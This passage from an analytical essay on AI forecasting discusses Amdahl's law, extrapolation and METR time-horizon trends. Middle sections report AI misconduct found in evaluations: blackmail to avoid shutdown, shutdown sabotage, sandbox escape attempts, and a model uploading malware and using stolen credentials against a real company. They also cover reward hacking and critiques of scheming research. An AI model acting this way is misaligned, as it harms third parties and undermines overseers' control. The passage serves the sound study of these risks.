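As *s* grows without limit, this approaches 1/(1 − *p*). Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much adding processors can speed up a program.

| Share of work sped up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The formula is arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on any technology having sped anything up before. But the share *p* is an estimate, and the ceiling is extremely sensitive to it. If AI can speed up 90% of research, the ceiling is tenfold, and at 99% it is a hundredfold. If we reject precedents, people who disagree about *p* can't use evidence from earlier kinds of automation to settle the question, so they would have to examine the research tasks themselves.

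The bound also assumes that the remaining work stays the same. If better analysis shows that the project needs only one day of growing cells instead of ten, the bound no longer applies. Forecasting models use elasticities to express economic estimates of how easily people can replace slow inputs with more AI. The bound also applies only to the time one project takes, so a laboratory with enough dishes could run a hundred projects side by side.

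A tenfold limit also isn't very reassuring. It would still allow ten years of research to happen in one.

### What the human brain proves

None of these limits rules out general intelligence, because people have it. The human brain is a physical object that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. One example is enough to prove that something is possible, so the argument doesn't need AI to resemble the brain. It also uses a present fact about people, which both weak and middle rejection allow. Someone could still hold that only living tissue can be generally intelligent, but they would need to say which of its properties a machine can't have.

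The brain shows that such a machine is possible, but not what building one would cost or when anyone will do it. It also doesn't show that anything far more intelligent is possible, though the physical limits leave plenty of room for it. Some forecasters use the brain to estimate how much computing power AGI needs, but this requires further assumptions.

One argument uses the evolution of the human brain to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it fairly soon. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) and raised the problem of observation selection. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence evolved, so all of them will find that it evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was.

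Suppose there are 10²⁰ habitable planets, and intelligence evolves on one in ten if it is easy to evolve and on one in a billion if it is hard. Either way, it evolves on at least 100 billion planets. Observers on all of them would find, as we do, that intelligence evolved on their own planet, so our observation seems to give no reason to think that intelligence is easy to evolve.

Philosophers disagree about this step. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favor hypotheses on which more observers exist. In this example, 100 million times as many planets are inhabited if intelligence evolves easily, so our existence would be strong evidence that it does. Shulman and Bostrom also looked for evidence that observer selection can't explain away. Octopuses and crows evolved considerable problem-solving abilities separately from our ancestors, and we would still be here if they hadn't.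 Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the objection might be wholly or only moderately defused, depending on how philosophers resolve such disputes.

Even if we solved the selection problem, we would learn only how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence on Earth, given billions of years. Using that to predict how long engineers will take to build it means treating evolution as a precedent, which even weak rejection rules out.

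## Experiments on current AI systems

Researchers can experiment on current AI systems by putting a model in a situation they have designed, recording what it does, then changing one detail and repeating the test. Suppose a model gets 1,000 chances to open files that its instructions forbid it to open, and it opens them 30 times. Researchers can report, without relying on analogy or precedent, that this model broke this rule in 3% of these trials.

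People usually also want to know whether the model will behave the same way for its users, and whether later, more capable models will too. Both are questions of external validity, the degree to which a result from one setting or system holds in another. Under weak rejection, we can use test results to answer both questions, but under middle rejection, we can use them to answer only the first.

### From the test to real use

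A model has the same weights in testing and in real use, so only the situation changes. We could use ordinary statistics to judge how far to trust a test result if the test situations were a random sample of real ones, but they rarely are. Researchers design unusual situations to provoke bad behavior, and users create situations that no researcher thought of. Models can also sometimes tell a test from real work and behave better during the test, as the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes.

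Researchers can measure how far good behavior spreads from one situation to another. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train such behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time on three tests of this type. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a very similar temptation, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this material brought it to about 1%.

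A very different training set, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, worked just as well. It used 3 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) instead of 85 million, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on temptations like those in the test didn't improve results on separate audits. Anthropic had used such training on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

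A developer can make a test less informative by training a model on it, because the score improves while the model's behavior elsewhere stays much the same. Kutasov and colleagues expect such training to fix the symptom but not the underlying problem. Earlier training can also affect what a model learns from alignment training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on documents describing different intended values.

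### A test that reached real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which a test accidentally turned into real use. Claude models doing hacking exercises were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

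Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the situation was simulated. If that belief explained its conduct, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. Researchers replayed the incident from various points with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that it had found a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Replaying that incident with different clues gave the following results.

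| Added clue | How often Opus 4.7 acted against the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a business registered years ago | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A forceful instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

These replays are more useful than a count of incidents because they separate two possible causes. Whether someone had forbidden the attack affected what Opus 4.7 did, but further proof that the company was real made almost no difference. We might therefore expect trouble in real use when nobody has told the model what is off limits.

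Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where users aren't telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But its tests before release hadn't revealed the behavior. None had combined mixed evidence about whether the environment was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. When researchers later built a test that did, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did serious harm in about a third of runs, always after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so the runs don't show what the models would do to a real system.

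### The extrapolator's circle

Predicting a later model's behavior is harder than predicting how a current model will behave in a new situation, because the weights change too. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but, as its title indicates, does not consider the problem solved.

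Inferring how a later model will behave from how today's model behaves is reasoning by analogy. For the inference to rest on more than resemblance, we need a reason to think that whatever caused the behavior in today's model will also operate in the later one. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls the difficulty of finding that reason the extrapolator's circle. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) gives a compact version. Suppose X causes Y in one population by causing Z, which causes Y. To be sure that this also happens in a second population, we would have to learn that X causes Z there and that Z causes Y. But then we would already know that X causes Y there, and we would not have needed to study the first population.

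For example, we might ask whether training that rewards a model for passing automatic checks would lead a future model to break rules at work. If we could establish that such training gives the model a habit of looking for loopholes, and that this habit makes it break rules, we wouldn't need experiments on today's models.

One response is to assume that results carry over unless we know of a relevant difference. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, objects that this makes extrapolation easier to justify the less we know. The rule would let us apply nearly any result to advanced AI because we know so little about it.

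Steel proposes comparing the source and the target at a few informative stages. Aflatoxins, poisons made by mold, cause liver cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. Deliberately exposing people to find out which animal they resemble would be unethical, so researchers compared how the three species process the poison. Mice neutralize it very effectively at the second stage of metabolism, while rats and humans don't. Human cells in a dish also developed the same kind of mutation as the cells of living rats. The rat was therefore the better model for humans, and researchers could conclude this without tracing the whole path to cancer in a human body.

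Khosrowi points out that this example has an advantage most predictions lack. People had already eaten aflatoxins and had more liver cancer, so the question was whether one had caused the other. When we predict the effect of something that hasn't happened yet, the target may have no stage to examine. A future AI is an extreme case, since researchers have no equivalent of human cells in a dish.

### Ways out of the circle

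Researchers may know the mechanism behind a behavior from how people build these systems. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations of the blackmail: safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, other training might have produced it, or safety training might have left a gap. Almost all of the safety training had consisted of conversations, so a model acting on its own with software tools might fall back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about treacherous machines. Two results favored the third explanation. Misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and it became less common after training on stories about well-behaved AIs, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

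This lets developers predict that a later model may behave like the machines it has read about wherever its safety training has a gap. They can look for gaps before they see any misconduct, because they know what they trained the model on. That knowledge is the kind of partial information about the target that Steel wanted. It doesn't show that the mechanism will be equally strong in a much more capable model, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about how their remedies scale.

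We can also see whether results have carried over from each model to the next. Anthropic gave its new version of the hacking exercise to eight models, listed here roughly from older to newer. In a separate test, the models had tasks they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, a closed computing environment.

| Model | Did severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
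|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The 82% for Mythos 5 would have been hard to predict from the first four rows, and expecting Mythos 5.1 to be at least as bad would also have been wrong. Neither column is steady enough to extrapolate the way forecasters extrapolate measured trends in capability.

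The swings do suggest that developers' choices matter. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and finished training it with more exercises in respecting limits. On a scale from 1 to 10 for how much they bent evidence to justify their actions, the copy averaged 2.8 and the released model 4.1. We can learn more about causes by comparing two versions of one model than by comparing models that differ in many ways. To apply this finding to a later model, we would still have to know how its developers will train it.

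A third possibility is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. If researchers could identify the internal process behind a behavior in one model, they could look for the same process in the next model without waiting for the behavior to appear. The evidence isn't yet good enough to rely on. For example, Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5 only "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state.

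Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain how such evidence can mislead. Researchers often use probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity. A probe trained to detect deception may instead react to villainous characters or high-stakes vocabulary, and when Gupta and colleagues tried two probes on purely honest texts, they got false alarms. Other work they cite found that some methods produce convincing explanations even of random networks. A probe that works on one model would also need fresh checks on the next, which brings back part of the circularity. Researchers also can't inspect a network before it exists, so interpretability could help with a decision to release a model but not with a forecast made years earlier.

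### Model organisms

Biologists study model organisms, such as rats, to learn about other species. AI researchers use the same term for a model that they deliberately give a flaw so that they can study it. For example, Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Anthropic then tested the variant in a simplified simulation of a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the eight ordinary models in the table above never did.

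The term "model organism" is an analogy to lab animals such as rats, but the inference doesn't have to depend on it. Without the analogy, we still have a comparison between models with different training, and it supports the claim that reward hacking in training can lead to serious misconduct elsewhere. The analogy would mislead anyone who took it as a reason to trust the results. Rats and humans share some mechanisms because they inherited much of their biology from common ancestors, whereas two AI models share a mechanism only to the extent that their designs and training produce it.

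Researchers also introduced the flaw themselves, so the 38% can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary model will have it. The figure helps show what happens if training rewards cheating, but developers have to find out separately how much of their training does.

A model organism can also produce the right behavior for the wrong reason. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) discusses this problem in research that uses language models as stand-ins for psychiatric patients. In two studies, a model's score for a mental state rose after one text and fell after another, as if a treatment had relieved the state. But a model could produce the same rise and fall by continuing the text plausibly. The paper calls this mechanistic substitution, a term it takes from an earlier work.

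The blackmail experiments raise the same possibility, because Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. An AI that sends real threats because they fit the story is still dangerous. But if it sent them to protect a lasting goal of its own, the problem would need a different remedy, and we would expect different behavior from later models.

### Scheming and the apes

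*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticizes research on whether AI systems scheme, that is, covertly and strategically pursue goals their makers didn't intend. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Many researchers thought they were close to a breakthrough. Then Herbert Terrace recorded the sessions with another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted every sign. The trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it, and Nim's longest "sentence" was a 16-sign string of repeated requests for an orange.

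Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in work on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory, and language that attributes beliefs and intentions to models without enough evidence. In one study, researchers told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. When the model did so, they presented the result as a warning that models may hide their abilities, but we would also expect this result from a model that follows instructions.

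In another of their examples, a model wavers when instructed both to finish its work at all costs and to shut down. They suggest running the same experiment with a choice between two desserts. If the model also wavers over dessert, the threatening story only made the result sound alarming.

None of these criticisms depends on the comparison with ape-language research. Without a control condition, an experimenter can't tell scheming from obedience, whatever happened in the ape studies. The comparison helps readers see the mistake, and it would become a hidden analogy only if someone concluded that research on scheming will collapse because research on ape language did. Summerfield and colleagues don't conclude that. They think scheming is possible in principle, and they concede that the comparison fails in one respect, because AI capabilities are growing fast.

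Defenders of the experiments accept much of the advice about controls. But if a company claims that its model never blackmails anyone, one well-documented case refutes the claim, even without a control condition. Controls matter for estimating how likely a model is to blackmail someone unprompted. Summerfield and colleagues answer that a single case may be a fluke, just as wrongly calling one ball out doesn't make a tennis player a cheat. Both points are sound, because even a fluke refutes "never" but can't establish a tendency.

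The dispute over language is harder to settle. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without being one. The reply is that users mostly meet one character, the helpful assistant, so that character's apparent beliefs and aims matter whatever lies behind them. Deception is also difficult to define without mentioning what the deceiver believes.

Later studies added some of the missing controls. Gupta and colleagues cite a study in which models sabotaged a shutdown even after being told to allow it, and a follow-up that traced much of this to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. They also examined emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Scoring the same answers with different AI judges and cutoffs gave misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. When they trained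 a small model on unpopular but harmless tastes in art and design, judges still rated 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. A similar rate after training on harmful examples would therefore be weak evidence that the harmful content caused the misalignment.

Such results lower confidence in particular numbers, but they do not show that the danger is imaginary. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) agrees that the experiments do not resemble real use closely enough, but finds that they still appear to indicate concerning behavior. It instead uses public sources to look for incidents outside the laboratory.

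### Arguing from an earlier system

Developers sometimes have to argue that a new model is safe before they have much experience with it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers can usually build one from a precise specification and known ways the system can fail. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that AI developers often have neither, because they discover what a model can do only after training it. Many therefore compare the new system with an existing one and argue that it is "no worse than baseline". Lee and colleagues list comparative arguments as one type of safety argument, and analogical reasoning as one kind of logic that can support them.

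Suppose model A has served customers for a year without a serious incident. Model B has the same design, similar training data and the same safeguards, and it scores no higher on tests of dangerous abilities. The developer argues that B is therefore about as safe as A. This argument from precedent is much stronger than the one from gorillas, because the developer has stated which similarities matter and a critic can test each of them on B, which already exists. If B turns out to be much better at hacking, A's year without serious incidents is no longer good evidence about B.

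Alignment tests may still miss important differences between models. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises in respecting limits and one without them. The version without them did about as well on alignment tests as an earlier model, Mythos Preview. It did slightly worse than the other version, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees also found it more usable, so Anthropic released it. After the incidents, the company concluded that leaving out the exercises had probably been a mistake.

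Small differences can also add up. If tests can miss a 10% increase in risk from one version to the next, ten versions in a row can pass as "no worse" while the risk grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Comparing every version with the same early model would make this drift easier to notice. But as new versions become more capable, they resemble that early model less, and its safety record becomes weaker evidence about them.

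## Extrapolating AI's own measured trends

Rates of misconduct vary erratically from one model to the next, but some measures of what AI systems can do have risen fairly steadily for years. To extrapolate such a measure, a forecaster plots it against each system's release date, fits a line and extends it. Weak rejection allows this method because it uses AI's own record instead of the history of other technologies, but middle rejection rules it out because every point on the graph is an earlier AI system.

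### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend of this kind is in the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, where length means how long a skilled person takes. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have results that a computer can check. For most of them, METR pays professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A model usually gets six tries at each task. METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's results, which we can write as

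*P* = 1/[1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ].

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *k* sets how quickly *P* falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 2 hours and *k* is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of 30-minute tasks, half of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 8-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. Performance is also much less even than the smooth curve suggests. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

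The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the doubling time. It was still 196 days since 2019, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Part of the apparent speedup came from the new tasks. On the old ones, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days.

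These differences matter a great deal after two years. The table starts from a 12-hour horizon, roughly METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and assumes a 40-hour working week.

| Doubling time | Growth in 24 months | Horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | 130 hours, or 3 weeks of work |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 770 hours, or 19 weeks |
| 89 days | about 300-fold | 3,600 hours, or 90 weeks |

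The starting point is uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that should take a person at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse when a task calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

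The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the ratios between them unchanged, so it doesn't affect the doubling time. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task, which could happen if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

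Other tests show a similar pattern. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of 4.8 months on its own machine-learning tasks, but estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 38 hours, three times METR's estimate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends but very different time horizons for other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer.

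Successive doublings may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, raises a different problem with the longest tasks. A project that takes a person months can usually be split among several people, so a team of AIs that can each work for two weeks might do much of it. Each AI's horizon would then be a poor measure of what the team could finish.

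### Scaling laws

A scaling law relates the resources used to train a model to its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. In a typical law, the loss is *L* + *a*/*C*ᵇ, where *C* is the computing power used in training, *L* is a floor, and researchers estimate *L*, *a* and *b* from smaller training runs. If *b* is 0.05, ten times the computing power removes about 11% of the loss above the floor. Such laws have been regular enough to help developers plan, and Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But a scaling law doesn't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss.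 According to OpenAI figures reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### Four curves through two points

Even a precise measurement doesn't determine which curve to extrapolate. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, an account of how its agents do on the company's own research. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 23% without help in March and 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

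A straight line through these points rises by 3.3 percentage points a month, so it reaches 100% about 16 months after October. A logistic curve instead multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor each month. The odds were 23 to 77 in March and 46 to 54 in October, which is 2.85 times as high. If they keep growing at that rate, the success rate will be near 90% when the straight line reaches 100%, and will reach 99% about 32 months after October. An exponential curve, which doubles every seven months, reaches 100% 8 months after October and then has to stop, since a success rate can't go any higher.

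| Curve | Months after October to reach 90% | Months to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 7 | 8 |
| Straight line | 13 | 16 |
| Logistic, leveling off at 100% | 16 | 32 |
| Logistic, leveling off at 60% | never | never |

All four curves pass through both points. The last curve would be right if 40% of the tasks needed something the agents can't learn to do. That could be true, since success rates in October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

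More data points help to choose between some curves but not others. METR compared several curves for models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. METR rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, but a logistic curve looks like an exponential at first. Its growth rate is *r*(1 − *H*/*K*), where *r* is the initial rate, *H* is the current horizon and *K* is the ceiling. When the horizon is a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 10% lower than at the start, which is too small a difference to detect in horizons as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6. The absence of slowing so far is evidence against a ceiling just above today's models, but not against one ten times higher.

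### How earlier extrapolations fared

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the field has few resolved forecasts to learn from. The ones we can check have overestimated progress in some cases and underestimated it in others.

The extrapolation in METR's 2025 paper has been partly successful. In METR's original measurements, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes. Nine months later, the historical seven-month doubling time would have given 137 minutes, and the four-month doubling time METR suggested for 2024 would have given 266. METR measured 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. The faster trend came much closer, but the confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so METR could reasonably call the year's progress consistent with the historical rate.

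On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. By March 5, Cotra thought the January forecast was much too low and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by December, though perhaps no test could measure it.

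Extrapolation can also overshoot when scores approach the maximum a test allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A straight line through those scores passes 100% in 2024. GPT-4o actually scored 88.7% that year, and GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model could score much above 93% without access to the answer key. The curve flattened because of the exam, so we can't infer that AI progress slowed.

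The same goes for extrapolating from tests to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections with the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI and Google with an 80% success rate. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times as long as the actual figure at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. For *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, the ratios were 111 and 114. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks events are several months ahead of that scenario, because METR found that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. Both could be right, since AI may be unable to finish long, messy projects alone and still save researchers a great deal of time.

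Pretraining loss is the clearest case of a measured trend that broke. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Someone at OpenAI who had extended the old line in January would have expected the next drop of 0.022 to take a year, but after the break a drop of that size took about seven weeks.

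### What keeps a trend going

A steady trend can continue while its causes change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. That difference doesn't show up in the loss, and someone who tracked only the index might not have noticed that pretraining had stalled.

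Some inputs can't keep growing at their recent pace. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year. After seven years it would cost $2.2 trillion, and after eleven it would cost more than the world produces in a year. So growth in spending has to slow, and any trend that depends on it will slow too unless something else makes up for it.

How much a shortage of money or chips would matter depends on what else drives progress. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than outsiders had generally estimated. If better methods account for most of the gains, a shortage would slow progress less than many people expect. But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.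 Researchers need it to find better methods, so a shortage would slow algorithmic progress as well.

"Algorithmic progress" can also include better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. These models used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the balance may be different for the largest models. If the balance is the same, the trend depends heavily on whether developers can keep finding or making better data.

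AI may now be driving the trend. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates a twofold speedup at Anthropic, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the speedup comes from AI's help with research. If so, better models should speed up research further. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

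The blogger nostalgebraist compares two speedups on a public index of capabilities in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credits AI agents with the 2024 speedup, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. In that case, each company sped up once, and we have no reason to expect another doubling.

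The break in OpenAI's loss has a similar rival explanation. gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. The steep part of the curve would then end once that backlog is used up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026), instead thinks a similar burst of advances could come as soon as 2027. The loss figures up to November fit both views.

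There may not have been a break. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. Two broader capability indices show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing a longer answer.

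### Moore's law and S-curves

Under weak rejection, neither Moore's law nor the S-curves of other technologies are evidence about AI. People who expect AI's exponential trends to last often mention that Moore's law held for decades, while those who expect the trends to bend often say that every technology starts slowly, grows rapidly and then plateaus. If we apply the removal test and take away chips, railways and telephones, the claims that exponential trends last and that all growth levels off lose their support. Moore's law can still help to predict progress in the chips that AI runs on, but these are one input to AI, and predicting them is not the same as predicting the trend in AI.

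People who expect AI progress to plateau and people who expect it to accelerate can both argue from mechanisms instead of analogies. The first group can point to limits on spending, a shortage of good data, or the difficulty of training models on work that computers can't check. The second can point to AI's growing share of AI research. These arguments require measurements of AI, but not comparisons with historical technologies such as the railway. They also have different implications for when the trend will change, while the claim that every technology follows an S-curve implies nothing about timing.

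The belief that a trend will continue is harder to classify. The philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented color, "grue", to show that any record of observations fits incompatible predictions, so a long run of doublings can't justify predicting another without a further assumption. For the near future, knowing how companies build AI can supply part of that assumption. Data centers take a long time to build, so a company's computing power for the next year depends largely on projects already under way, and developers are often testing a stronger model before they release the current one. We can't infer much from either fact about AI ten years from now. A forecaster who extends the trend that far needs a reason to think its causes will last. If the only reason is that Moore's law held for a long time, the forecast relies on an unstated analogy.

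## What goes into quantitative AI forecasts

A forecaster who doubts that a trend will last can try to model what causes it. Forecasters get some of the inputs to such a model by measuring AI systems, take a few from physics, borrow others from different fields, and estimate the rest using their own judgment. Someone who rejects precedents needs new support for the borrowed inputs, and for any estimates that rest on a hidden analogy.

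### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* forecasts when a developer could afford enough computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, Cotra based her estimate of the computation required on the human brain. The computation that went into a brain can be counted in several ways, so she used six estimates, or anchors.

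The lifetime anchor counts what one brain computes from birth to age 32, and the evolution anchor counts what all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons. Three more anchors assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain. They differ in how much experience, from seconds to years, it takes to tell whether a change to the network helped. The genome anchor assumes a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

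The table gives Cotra's median for each anchor, in arithmetic operations using 2020 algorithms. The last two columns come from a simplified calculation that starts from 10²³ operations in 2020, roughly the amount used to train GPT-3, and assumes that effective compute grows at a constant rate. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

| Anchor | Operations | Weight | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
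|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Network, short experience | 10³² | 15% | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Network, medium experience | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Network, long experience | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

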